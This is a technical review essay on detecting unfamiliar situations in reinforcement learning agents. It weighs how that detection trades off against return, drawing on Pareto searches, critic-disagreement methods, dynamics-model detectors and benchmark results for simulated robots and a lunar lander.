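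The hypervolume was 1.02 times that of three earlier models combined (the original agent and two anomaly detectors). The researchers call this Pareto dominance, but a 2% larger area does not mean that the new policies dominate every old one. They also don't compare the result with 21 weighted sums, so the gain may come from having many policies and not from the Chebyshev formula. Inputs made a bigger difference, as the ratio fell to 0.72 and no policy met the strict limit when the policies received a 128-number summary of each alert instead of a few hand-picked features.

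The measure of wasted reviews is also lenient, because it scores groups of similar alerts. By this measure, the original agent's 32 top-ranked groups contained no waste. But the researchers later drew 3,027 alerts from those groups for a test with analysts, and only 43% were real threats.

In this study, detection is the task itself. The agent's decision to pass on an alert is either useful or wasteful, so a reward can score it directly, unlike the storeroom robot's ability to recognise an unfamiliar room.

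## What did the Pareto search find, and did it remove the conflict?

In their search, Bykovets and colleagues trained many agents for each method on each of the four robots. They trained one agent for each combination of settings, such as the number of masks, dropout rate, learning rate and network size, and plotted its return against its ROC-AUC on observations with added noise. They published the plots without a list of the undominated agents or a hypervolume, so readers can compare the shapes of the clouds of points but not exact numbers.

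Masksembles had the most settings that did well on both return and detection, and its best agents often came close to the baseline's return. Fewer dropout and dropconnect agents did well on both, and those that did were noticeably worse at detection. Ensembles could detect noise well but rarely learned a good policy.

Having many good settings is useful because an engineer is more likely to find one. If a fifth of a method's settings are good, ten random tries have an 89% chance of including at least one. If only one in fifty is good, the chance is 18%.

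In the benchmark, Masksembles earned less reward than plain PPO on all four robots. Part of that loss probably came from using settings tuned for plain PPO, since some Masksembles agents in the search came close to the baseline. But Bykovets and colleagues still list lower return in some tasks as a limitation, and say only that "particular runs" come very close.

### A better point or a better front

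Choosing an agent from a Pareto front does not reduce the conflict. Suppose the front contains one agent with the full baseline return and a ROC-AUC of 0.60, and another with 90% of the return and a ROC-AUC of 0.80. Switching between them only trades return for detection. An agent with 98% of the return and a ROC-AUC of 0.85 would reduce the conflict, because it beats the 90% agent on both measures and moves the front outwards.

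A search can find such an agent only if some combination of the available settings produces it. If none does, someone has to change the method, the network or the training objective.

Network width is the clearest example in the study. Bykovets and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 64 to 128 units in Ant, and only Masksembles improved. In Walker2d, they compared 64, 96 and 128 units. Return rose clearly with width for Masksembles and slightly for dropout, but hardly changed for plain PPO and the ensembles.

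They suggest that wider layers make up for the units that each mask switches off. If this is right, part of the lost return came from the small size of the sub-models rather than from a basic conflict between return and detection. An engineer could recover that part with a larger network, although doubling the width of two neighbouring layers quadruples the number of connections between them.

The evidence is weak because the Ant comparison uses only three runs at 64 units and two at 128. Bykovets and colleagues also report only return for these networks, not detection. Detection might well be no worse after the change in width, since the overlap between masks depends on the scale and not on the width.

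### What would count as removing the conflict

The conflict would be gone if one agent matched plain PPO's return and also reliably detected kinds of change not used in the search. To show this, researchers would have to tune plain PPO just as thoroughly, retrain the chosen settings with new random seeds and compare the averages.

Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier for the benchmark, a reliable detector, such as one that catches 90% of unfamiliar states with a false-alarm rate of 1%, needs a ROC-AUC of about 0.995. The highest value for Masksembles in the benchmark was 0.88.

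The search did not meet this standard. Its best agents came close to the baseline's return in single runs, and their detection was tested only on noise. The benchmark tested altered physics with the settings tuned for plain PPO, but Bykovets and colleagues report no such test for the best agents from the search. They present the Pareto problem as a way to overcome the trade-off, but their results support the weaker conclusion that tuning reduces the return lost by using Masksembles for detection, by an amount nobody has measured.

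### Noise as a substitute for unfamiliar states

Bykovets and colleagues chose noise because it is efficient in a large search, and they acknowledge that it seems to create more obvious OOD states than altered physics does. A rough calculation for HalfCheetah, whose observation consists of 17 readings, shows why. Suppose the readings are independent, each normally follows a bell curve, and the noise shifts each by up to two standard deviations in either direction. At least one reading is then more than three standard deviations from its average in about half of the noisy states, compared with fewer than 5% of ordinary states, so a simple range check would catch many of the noisy states. Weaker gravity, however, may leave every reading within its usual range and change only which postures and speeds occur together.

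If noise were only easier to detect, every agent's ROC-AUC would be too high, but the agents might still be ranked correctly. It is worse if the ranking changes, as in this invented example.

| Agent | Return ÷ baseline | ROC-AUC, noise | ROC-AUC, altered gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When the search tests detection on noise, agents A and B form the Pareto front and C is discarded. When it tests detection on altered gravity, A and C form the front and A dominates B. An engineer who searched with noise would therefore have discarded the only agent that detects altered gravity well.

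Such reversals do happen between detectors. Mittag and colleagues applied eight detectors to one fixed lunar-lander policy. A detector that uses statistics of the last few readings was best at spotting noisy sensors, with a ROC-AUC of 0.999, but scored only 0.533 when the readings arrived late. A detector that predicts the next state from the current state and action did better on late readings, at 0.697.

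Detection scores also depend on the strength of the change. Mittag and colleagues used the prediction-based detector to look for altered dynamics. Its ROC-AUC was 0.61 when each movement was 15% larger than normal and 0.93 when each movement was 120% larger. The strength a tester chooses could therefore greatly shift the same agent's position on a plot of return against detection.

Masksembles had an advantage with both noise and altered physics. This supports the choice of method, but it doesn't show that the best settings for detecting noise are also the best for detecting altered physics. A future search could include several kinds of change and score each agent by its worst ROC-AUC, which would keep C on the front in the example above. Each evaluation would take more computation, though, and the search would still leave out some kinds of change.

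### The luck of the best run

Because Bykovets and colleagues trained each combination of settings only once, some of their best agents may have been lucky. Suppose five combinations all earn 90% of the baseline's return on average, but in single runs they earn 84%, 87%, 90%, 92% and 97%. An engineer who picks the combination that reached 97% and trains it again should expect about 90%.

The effect grows with the number of settings. If all 190 settings earn 90% of the baseline's reward on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs, the best single run will reach about 104%. The method will seem to beat the baseline, although each of its settings is 10% worse on average.

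Luck can also create the appearance of a trade-off. On any Pareto front, agents with higher return have lower ROC-AUC, since otherwise one would dominate another. Suppose an engineer trains 190 agents with identical settings, and luck affects return and ROC-AUC independently. The expected number of undominated agents is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/190 ≈ 5.8

These six or so agents would form a sloping front even though they have the same settings, so a sloping front made of single runs is weak evidence that return and detection conflict.

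Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often supervised learning searches that pick the best noisy score replace a better setting with a worse one. They subtracted the lowest true error among all the settings that had led at some point from the true error of the final choice, then divided the difference by the largest improvement over the starting setting. If the error starts at 20%, falls to 10% and ends at 12%, the search has lost a fifth of its improvement. About 60% of searches lost nothing, but about 10% ended with a setting worse than the one they started from. These figures exclude searches that barely improved on the starting setting at any point. The problem is probably more serious in reinforcement learning, where two runs with the same settings can produce quite different agents.

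An engineer can correct for luck by training the promising settings again. Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, rank settings by

average return − α · variance of return

where both quantities refer to repeated training runs and α expresses how much the engineer dislikes unreliable training. Their program trains each setting at least twice and at most 20 times. It stops early if even an optimistic estimate of the setting's score is below a pessimistic estimate for the best setting so far.

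Che and colleagues tested this on 19 combinations of algorithm and task, using stored results from 512 settings with 50 runs each. Their program needed an average of 194 training runs to close three quarters of the initial gap to the best score. The same approach needed 305 when it trained every setting 20 times, and a method that ignored variance needed 359. Training every setting only twice took 148 runs but led to worse settings by the end of the search.

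They optimised return and its reliability, but not detection. The same idea could work for a two-objective search, which would stop retraining one setting once another setting's pessimistic results dominate the first setting's optimistic ones.

### What an average return hides

A trained agent's return varies from episode to episode. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) measured this variation by running ten trained policies per algorithm 256 times each. It compared two off-policy algorithms, SAC and TD3, with an evolution strategy (ES), which tests random changes to the network's weights and moves towards those that raise the return. A fourth algorithm, R-ES, is an evolution strategy that is also designed to make the return consistent across 32 repeated evaluations.

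The table shows Flageat and colleagues' results for Ant with random starting positions. The median absolute deviation is the distance from the median return within which half of the episodes fall. The standard deviations are approximate, calculated from their reported scores.

| Algorithm | Average return | Median absolute deviation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 7,269 | 1.70 | 770 |
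| TD3 | 4,796 | 0.74 | 800 |
| ES | 5,306 | 0.31 | 50 |
| R-ES | 5,156 | 0.11 | 20 |

SAC earned the most and R-ES was the most consistent, so they are at opposite ends of the front. SAC's typical deviation is tiny, but its standard deviation is large, which suggests that nearly all episodes went well and a few went very badly. For comparison, an agent that earns 7,400 in 99% of episodes and nothing in the rest has a standard deviation of about 740.

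A short evaluation can easily miss rare failures. If 1% of episodes fail, ten test episodes will include no failures about 90% of the time. Bykovets and colleagues used ten episodes per agent in their benchmark, so two agents with the same measured return could fail at quite different rates. Rare failures also matter for detection, because they are among the times an alarm would be most useful.

Flageat and colleagues suggest comparing policies by

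average return − α · spread

where the user chooses α. This raises a common objection to Pareto methods, which is that a person still has to decide how much one objective is worth in terms of the other. With the median absolute deviation as the spread, R-ES overtakes SAC only when α is above about 1,300. With the standard deviation, it does so at about 2.8. The user therefore has to choose both a weight and a measure of spread, and a weight that suits one measure makes no sense for the other.

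Someone has to decide how much weight to give detection relative to reward, with or without a Pareto search. Plain PPO effectively gives detection zero weight, and no algorithm can work out from the data how bad a crash would be for a particular operator. A Pareto front at least shows the operator the options before they decide.

### The cost of the search

The search used 760 training runs per robot, or 3,040 in all. Bykovets and colleagues trained each benchmark agent for 10 million steps in Ant and 1 million steps on each of the other robots. If the search used the same budgets, it took almost 10 billion simulated steps, compared with 13 million for training plain PPO once on each robot. Training every setting ten times would require 30,400 runs. Retraining only the ten best settings for each method and robot, ten times each, would add 1,600 runs, about half the original number.

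This many runs is practical for simulated robots that can run in parallel, but not for one that has to learn on real hardware. The runs are also needed only once, before deployment. An engineer who has already chosen Masksembles needs a quarter of them, and the finished agent produces all its sub-models' outputs in a single pass through the network.

### Recent work on both aims

Recent research on OOD detection in agents mostly does not optimise for return. A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trains many agents, scores each on return and OOD detection, and looks for the Pareto front.

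*DEEDEE* (2025), for example, tests detectors on episodes from policies that were already optimised for their tasks. Mittag and colleagues had likewise finished their lander policy before they tested any detector. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors across several tasks, including HalfCheetah and Ant. It reports the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like ROC-AUC, is 1 for a perfect detector. In HalfCheetah, a detector based on time-series features scored 0.96 and one based on reconstruction error scored 0.95. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the time-series detector scored only 0.71 and the reconstruction detector 0.92. The best detector for one task may therefore be a poor choice for another, even if return is ignored.

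The closest attempt is *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which uses disagreement between critics in an actor-critic algorithm to detect OOD cases and also adapts the policy. It builds on ensembles trained to disagree in uncertain regions, an approach meant to improve both accuracy on familiar data and OOD detection. Adding such a term to the training objective could move the Pareto front outwards, because it changes which agents training can produce. To test this for PPO, researchers would need to train agents with and without the term and measure both return and OOD detection in each agent.

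## Does an agent that copes better with change also flag it less?

So far, return has mostly meant what an agent earns under familiar conditions. Engineers also want return to stay high when conditions change, which creates a second conflict with detection. One way to make a robot cope with tables of any colour is to train its network to respond to them all the same way. A detector that relies on that network's features then has little information for detecting a change in colour.

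Majumdar (2025), in *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, built a training method on this idea. A simulated robot learned from 300 demonstrations to place a red block in a bowl, and the table and bowl changed colour slightly after every hundred. With ordinary training, a detector that compared the network's features from scene to scene reacted strongly to the first colour change. Majumdar then trained the network to minimise

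task error + λ · (the detector's evidence of a change)

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The features no longer gave the colour change away, and the robot kept succeeding when the colours changed much more. The ordinary robot's success rate dropped sharply under the same test. This was imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, but it shows the tension directly, because the robot generalised by hiding the change from the detector.

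The missing alarm does no harm here, because the colour of the table doesn't affect where the block should go. On the wet storeroom floor, a network that ignores the sheen also gives no warning, but the robot slides. An engineer who looks only at the detection score cannot tell these cases apart.

### New, or beyond the agent's skill

*Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022), an article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes a robot that has learned to stack cubes. Someone then replaces one cube with a bigger cube or a sphere. A detector that compares images flags both because they look new, but only the sphere is beyond the robot's skill.

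Even the bigger cube may be less safe than it looks. Haider and colleagues' robot arm usually failed when its box was doubled in every dimension. That was a different task, but the failures show how easily a person could misjudge which changes a robot can handle.

Whether generalisation and detection conflict depends on what the alarm should mean. Suppose agent A fails in 80 of 100 changed episodes and agent B fails in 10. Each has a detector that scores every failure above every success, but cannot distinguish successes under changed conditions from ordinary episodes. If the alarm should mean "I cannot handle this", both detectors are perfect. If it should mean "this is new", and f is the share of changed episodes that fail, then

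ROC-AUC = f · 1 + (1 − f) · ½

which gives 0.90 for A and 0.55 for B. By this measure, B's detector is almost useless, and the only reason is that B is the better agent. Anyone who plotted return under changed conditions against this ROC-AUC would find a trade-off that comes entirely from the labels.

Labelling states as new is easier, because an engineer can do it without knowing how an episode will end. Fraunhofer considers the cautious assumption that "everything new is dangerous" quite limiting. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) shows that this assumption can work badly in practice. With thresholds set on successful runs under familiar conditions, most detectors did worse when real robots started from unfamiliar conditions. In some cases they flagged nearly all the successful runs.

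Some recent robotics research therefore ties the alarm to failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise the alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the planned actions are uncertain. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, call in a human expert after repeated warnings, then retrain the robot on the expert's corrections.

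The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) allows for both meanings by defining the goal of detection as finding inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The operator chooses where the model should not generalize, and may want a person to check every sphere even after the robot has learned to stack some of them.

### The conflict in image classifiers

The two aims are easier to separate in image classification. A noisy photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so the classifier should label it as a dog. If the training classes did not include dogs, the classifier should reject the photograph.

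In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that popular ways of improving rejection make the labelling of noisy photographs worse. One of these methods adds foreign images to the training data and trains the classifier to spread its probabilities evenly over all classes for them. The table shows the effect of giving this part of the training more weight. The last column is the share of foreign images that the classifier accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

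| Weight on detection | Errors on noisy photographs | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 35.2% |
| 0.0005 | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.005 | 15.5% | 6.4% |
| 0.05 | 18.0% | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 5.6% |

Each column measures something an operator would want to reduce, so this trade-off does not come from the labels. Zhang and colleagues explain it with a theorem about methods that flatten the class probabilities. If noisy photographs and foreign images are similar enough for the network, flattening the probabilities for the foreign images also flattens them for the noisy photographs, which raises the classification error.

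Their remedy uses different quantities for the label and the alarm. The network gives each class an amount of evidence. Amounts of 90 and 10 give the first class a probability of 90%, as do 9 and 1, but the smaller total leaves more doubt about that probability. Training increases this doubt for foreign images while holding the class probabilities roughly fixed. In one comparison, the classifier labelled 88.0% of noisy photographs correctly and accepted 5.9% of foreign images. Without training for detection, the figures were 87.4% and 42.0%.

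The conflict between the two aims therefore came largely from using one quantity for both. But the method needs foreign images for training, and the gain was much smaller on a harder task with 200 classes, where the classifier still accepted 49% of foreign images, down from 58%. In *Theoretical Grounding of Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Reinforcement Learning Optimizer*, Sekeh and Zhang (2026) pursue the same two aims for classifiers whose inputs keep changing after deployment.

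### Four requirements for an agent's uncertainty

Charpentier and colleagues had already set out both aims for agents in 2022, as part of four requirements:

1. As an agent trains longer in one environment, its epistemic uncertainty there should fall.
2. During training, choosing actions by sampling from epistemic uncertainty should lead to faster learning than sampling from aleatoric uncertainty.
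3. After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments that are very different from the training environment.
4. After training, sampling from epistemic uncertainty should also earn more reward in changed environments than sampling from aleatoric uncertainty.

With an ensemble, sampling from epistemic uncertainty means picking one network at random and taking the action it rates highest. Sampling from aleatoric uncertainty means drawing a possible outcome for each action, including the effects of chance, and taking the action with the best draw.

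Charpentier and colleagues point out a trade-off between requiring an agent to generalise to new environments and requiring it to be uncertain in them. They answer that no agent can generalise to every environment, so its uncertainty should be high where it fails to generalise. This in effect defines an alarm as a sign that the agent cannot handle its environment.

They tested the requirements on deep Q-networks (DQN), a form of value-based learning, using four uncertainty methods. Dropout measures disagreement among 80 masked versions of one network, and ensembles measure disagreement among 80 separate networks. The other two methods depend on how close a state is to the training data.

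In deep kernel learning, a network turns the state into a list of features, and a Gaussian process compares these with a set of learned reference points. The farther the features are from all the reference points, the closer the uncertainty gets to its maximum. An evidential network estimates how densely the training data cover the region around a state. It then mixes its own prediction with a vague default:

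result = (n₀ · default + n · prediction) / (n₀ + n)

Here n is the estimated amount of nearby evidence, and n₀, which Charpentier and colleagues set to 1, is the weight of the default. The network's prediction makes up 99% of the result when n = 99, but only about 1% when n = 0.01, so the uncertainty is then close to that of the default. Under some technical assumptions, both methods provably give high uncertainty for extreme inputs. This guarantee does not cover a state that looks ordinary but follows unfamiliar physics.

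### Which agents did well on both

Charpentier and colleagues trained agents on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, with five random seeds each, and saved 20 snapshots during training. For each snapshot, they measured the return under normal conditions and how well the agent's uncertainty separated normal states from pure random noise. They also distorted the observations, disturbed the actions and altered physical properties such as gravity or the length of the pole, gradually increasing each change.

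Deep kernel learning and the evidential network did well on both return and detection. All four methods learned at a similar speed, but dropout and ensembles were poor at detecting the noise. When the observations became more distorted, every agent's return fell, and the two distance-based methods consistently showed more uncertainty. Disturbed actions were the hardest to detect, probably because a faulty motor at first leaves the observations looking normal.

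The noise test should have been easy, because a CartPole episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees, and random noise gives a larger angle about 79% of the time. A simple range check would catch most noise states. Yet 80 networks still did poorly, which also shows that the weakness of ensembles is not limited to PPO. But Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro got excellent results from ensembles on the same task with off-policy algorithms, so the details of training and testing clearly matter.

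Adding uncertainty did not lower return in these experiments. Plain DQN learned more slowly on CartPole and had less stable returns under changed conditions in LunarLander. Charpentier and colleagues published their results as curves without tables. They compare methods with one another but do not discuss whether a single agent's detection gets worse as its return rises, although the 20 snapshots could be used to test this.

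Charpentier and colleagues' videos of the evidential network in LunarLander show what a useful score could look like. With moderately distorted observations, the lander avoids crashing, and its uncertainty rises as it drifts away from the landing zone. With distortion four times as strong, it crashes, and the uncertainty is much higher just before impact. The score ranks the two cases correctly, but an operator would still need a threshold between them, and they did not test one.

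### Training on change and flagging the rest

Domain randomisation is a common way to prepare agents for change. Engineers train the agent in many versions of a simulator, for example with different masses and levels of friction, so that the real world is more likely to resemble one of them. A good detector should then stop flagging the changes included in training, because they are now familiar.

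In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues combine this approach with a moving alarm boundary. Their method, uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning (UARL), works as follows:

1. Run an existing policy in the normal simulator and record the data.
2. Widen the range of one property, such as the robot's mass, and record a second dataset there.
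3. Train the new policy and several critics. The critics learn accurate values on the first dataset, and an extra term pushes them away from consistent values on the second.
4. Measure the critics' disagreement on a small set of recordings from the environment where the robot will work.
5. If the disagreement is below a threshold, deploy the policy. Otherwise, add the second dataset to the familiar data, widen the range again and continue training.

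The extra term in step 3 is

λ · exp(−(Q − target)² / 2δ²)

where Q is a critic's estimate of the return, and the target is the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. With δ = 0.01, the exponential is 1 when the estimate matches the target, 0.61 when they differ by 0.01, and only 0.01 when they differ by 0.03. Training can therefore make this penalty very small by moving each critic slightly off target.

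Danesh and colleagues rely on the critics' different random starting points to make them diverge, because the term does not directly push them apart. If all the critics moved in the same direction, they would still agree.

To set the threshold, they record the critics' disagreement in 100 familiar runs. They describe the threshold as the 5th percentile of these values in one place and as a 95% confidence limit in another. The second description is presumably right, because a threshold at the 5th percentile would flag 95% of familiar runs.

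They also found that returns in the target environment rose as disagreement on the recordings fell. That suggests the score measures what the agent can handle as well as what is new to it. But the comparison covers only three stages of training, and each stage both made the target conditions more familiar and improved the policy. It does not show that the score can identify which runs within a single stage will fail.

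### Comparison with other offline methods

Danesh and colleagues compared UARL with five methods that learn from recorded data. AWAC favours recorded actions that turned out better than expected. EDAC trains ten critics to differ in how their estimates respond to changes in the action. DARL estimates uncertainty from distance to the data, while PBRL and RORL are designed to make the policy more robust. They ran the test on the simulated robot Ant, widening the familiar range from its normal mass to 5 times and then 10 times that mass.

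| Method | Separation of familiar and unfamiliar masses |
|---|---|
| UARL added to AWAC | Consistent at all three stages |
| AWAC | Worse than with UARL |
| EDAC | Strong after the first fine-tuning, rare after the second |
| DARL | Good only before fine-tuning |
| PBRL and RORL | Poor |

Learning to cope with more masses may have weakened EDAC's detection, but the experiment does not separate this explanation from two others. The test got harder, because the next mass outside the familiar range was at first 5 times the highest familiar mass, then 2 times, and finally 1.5 times. The critics may also have become more alike during fine-tuning.

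The evidence on return is less complete. Across five simulated robots, adding UARL to AWAC and two other algorithms generally maintained or raised the return. UARL also performed well against EDAC while using two critics instead of ten. For DARL, PBRL and RORL, Danesh and colleagues discuss only detection. If a RORL agent walks well with an unfamiliar mass, its low uncertainty is a fault if the alarm means "new" but correct if it means "cannot handle". We would need the agent's return to know which applies.

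In another experiment, Danesh and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and raised it to 0.8 in the middle of an episode. Only the UARL agents' disagreement rose sharply. Three rival methods, H2O, VGDF and RLPD, gave no reliable signal, which the researchers count as a failure to detect the change. However, these three had also trained on data with a friction of 0.8, so the change was not new to them, and their returns fell less than UARL's. An alarm would therefore arguably have been wrong under either meaning.

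### A PPO agent that kept its return

In UARL's most relevant experiment for PPO, Danesh and colleagues trained a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with and without the extra term, using five random seeds. Both versions reached almost the same return. With the term, the critics' disagreement clearly separated familiar from unfamiliar masses and friction levels, while plain PPO's scores overlapped heavily.

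This is direct evidence that a PPO agent can gain a useful detector without losing return. It also fits the argument about shared data. Two critics here shared one policy, which produced all the training data, so they could differ without producing conflicting behaviour. In contrast, each of Bykovets and colleagues' sub-models had its own actor and critic.

The result is limited because the robot walked on flat ground and the unfamiliar conditions were stronger versions of the changes used to train the critics. Critics that learn to disagree about extra mass may give no warning about a broken leg. Danesh and colleagues report no ROC-AUC for this test, so we cannot compare it directly with Masksembles.

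They then used the method on a real ANYmal. They first recorded ten runs with a safe default controller and measured the critics' disagreement on this data. The disagreement exceeded the threshold for the policy trained with up to 1 kg added to or removed from the robot's body, so they did not deploy that policy. After they widened the range to 3 kg and trained further, the disagreement fell below the threshold. They applied the same procedure to friction, and the resulting policy completed every one-minute trial on concrete, carpet and terrazzo, including trials with a 3 kg load.

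Danesh and colleagues say the alarm correctly blocked the first policy, but they don't report testing that policy on the real robot. The policy had walked stably in simulation and might have done so on the real floors too.

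## Does a separate detector avoid the trade-off?

UARL changes how the critics train, but an engineer can instead train the agent for return only, freeze the finished policy, and attach a separate detector. The policy then earns the same return as it would without the detector, until an alarm interrupts it. The detector can also work from the sensor readings instead of the policy's features, so it can use information that training for reward has discarded.

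### Predicting the next state

Many separate detectors learn how the environment normally behaves. The engineer records the frozen policy under normal conditions and trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. Once the robot is deployed, the detector compares each prediction with the actual next state. A large error suggests that the environment has changed.

A probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM) uses several networks, each of which outputs a bell curve of possible next states instead of a single guess. The detector draws samples from every curve and scores the transition by the sample that came closest:

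score = min over m and k of ‖s′ − ŝₘₖ‖²

Here s′ is the next state that occurred and ŝₘₖ is the k-th sample from network m. Suppose a wheel command normally moves the storeroom robot 0.50 m, and the samples are 0.47, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.53 m. On the usual floor the robot moves 0.50 m, the closest sample is off by 0.01, and the score is 0.0001. On a waxed floor it slides 0.70 m, the closest sample is off by 0.17, and the score is 0.029, almost 300 times as high. Because the score uses the closest sample, a chance slip on the oily patch gets a low score as long as one of the samples was also a slip.

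Disagreement between networks would probably miss the wax at first, because the position, speed and command are all familiar and the networks would make similar predictions. PEDM also uses the outcome, so it cannot raise an alarm until the robot has slid once. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, PEDM had an average ROC-AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.720 for disagreement between dynamics networks.

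### What a detection guarantee covers

To build a detector with a guaranteed detection rate, Prashant and colleagues trained five conditional variational autoencoders. Given the previous state, each network compresses the next state into a short code and then reconstructs it. The networks reconstruct common transitions accurately and rare ones poorly, so a large reconstruction error can indicate either a rarely visited state or changed dynamics.

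To set the threshold, Prashant and colleagues sort the errors on familiar transitions from smallest to largest and take the one a fraction δ of the way up the list. The detector raises an alarm when all five networks' errors reach this threshold. They say this guarantees a true-positive rate of 1 − δ, so δ = 0.05 should catch 95% of OOD transitions.

The guarantee assumes that errors on OOD transitions are at least as large as errors on familiar ones, which cannot be checked during calibration. With δ = 0.05, about 95% of familiar errors lie above the threshold. If the assumption holds, a single network will flag at least 95% of OOD transitions, but it will also flag about 95% of familiar ones. Requiring all five networks to agree reduces the false alarms, to 77% of familiar transitions if the networks' errors are independent. It also makes real anomalies easier to miss, so the 95% detection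 rate is no longer guaranteed for the group. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate.

An engineer can guarantee a low false-alarm rate using only familiar data, by setting the threshold near the top of that data's anomaly scores. A useful guarantee against missed anomalies would require knowing something about them in advance.

The detector outperformed its rivals in most tests. Its overall ROC-AUC ranged from 0.759 on CartPole to 0.875 on Ant. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, it would catch 9% to 24% of OOD steps at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its advantage was mainly in detecting changed environments. For rarely visited states in an unchanged environment, a dropout-based uncertainty score was about as good on LunarLander (0.850 against 0.852) and better on Pendulum (0.823 against 0.797).

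### Anomalies that unfold over time

A smudge on a camera lens distorts every picture in a similar way, so the errors are correlated over time. Most earlier benchmarks used noise that was independent from step to step, or a lasting change such as weaker gravity. Nasvytis and colleagues tested noise of an ordinary size that was correlated over time.

They first trained agents with independent noise on their observations or states, so that noise as such was familiar. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise began to follow

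Yₜ = φ · Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Yₜ is the noise at step t, εₜ is a fresh random number and φ is the strength of the correlation. The magnitude of the noise stayed the same. PEDM's average ROC-AUC was 0.51 when the observation consisted only of noise, 0.59 when the noise affected a robot's or game's observations, and 0.57 when it affected the underlying state.

In the noise-only case, the last reading doesn't help predict the next one during training, so the best prediction is always the average. When the noise becomes correlated, the readings vary around that average as much as before, so the prediction errors have the same distribution. No threshold on a single step's error can therefore distinguish correlated noise from the noise seen in training.

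Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER, a detector that analyses the last ten steps together. It calculates hundreds of statistics for each sensor reading, such as peaks and correlations over time. It then uses isolation forests, sets of random decision trees that give a high score to any point they can separate from the rest in a few splits. DEXTER did better than PEDM in nearly all the correlated tests.

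*DEEDEE* reduces DEXTER's 794 statistics to two. One is the average over the window, and the other is the similarity between the latest reading and the earlier ones:

similarity = s · exp(−d / σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and each of the others, and s and σ are settings. The paper leaves open why this detects correlated noise without measuring correlation. A short calculation suggests an answer. For independent noise with variance v, the nine differences in a ten-step window add up to an average d of 18v. If neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.95, the average d is about 4v. The latest reading is unusually close to its predecessors, and the similarity rises.

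The table shows the published ROC-AUCs averaged over 24 tests with correlated noise, and over five severe, sudden changes to Reacher, a simulated arm that moves its tip to a target. The training times come from a different simulated arm.

| Detector | Correlated noise | Severe sudden changes | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.60 | 0.89 | 4 minutes |
| DEXTER | 0.75 | 0.68 | 20 minutes |
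| DEEDEE | 0.82 | 0.68 | 2 seconds |

DEEDEE does not replace PEDM, despite its impressive speed. When Nasvytis and colleagues added a severe constant offset to the actions in CartPole, a version of PEDM that accumulates its scores raised the alarm after 1.1 steps on average, while the corresponding version of DEXTER took 52.8. They suggest combining the two approaches, which seems sensible, although a second detector adds its own false alarms.

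### Good ranking, late alarms

OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag and colleagues, July 2026) compares eight detectors on nine anomalies, using one frozen policy for a lunar lander trained by value-based learning. Five of the anomalies alter the recorded observations: added noise, missing readings, scrambled readings, a sudden shift and a delay. The other four change the flight itself, through a stuck engine control or movements that become larger at once, gradually, or only while the main engine fires.

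Each anomaly began at step 166 and could last for 334 steps. The table shows averages over all nine anomalies. The third column is the share of ordinary steps that a detector flags with its threshold set low enough to catch 95% of anomalous steps. The last column uses each detector's own threshold and counts a missed anomaly as 334 steps.

| Detector | ROC-AUC | False alarms at 95% detection | Steps to first alarm |
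|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of familiar states | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement of dynamics networks | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Divergence of nearby trajectories | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Accumulated deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

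PEDM ranked anomalous steps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score on held-out familiar data, and most anomalous steps scored below it. When the lander's movements became larger at once, PEDM had a ROC-AUC of 0.927 but took 297 steps to raise an alarm, by which time a lander has probably landed or crashed. The time-series detector had a ROC-AUC of 0.899 and took 27 steps. When only the main engine was affected, PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes.

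Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in a common way of testing detectors. Many scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If a tester compares steps after the anomaly with earlier steps of the same flight, the drift looks like detection. The detector based on diverging trajectories scored 0.90 this way, and 0.81 on flights that contained no anomaly. Comparing each anomalous step with the same moment of a normal flight reduced its score to 0.54.

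The numbers come from one policy in one simulated task, so the order of the detectors may not hold elsewhere.

### A new detector whose main idea added nothing

The same three researchers later extended the benchmark in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two networks, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the previous state from the next. Some transitions are hard to predict in either direction because they are complicated. Subtracting one network's log-likelihood from the other's should cancel this difficulty and leave only what is abnormal.

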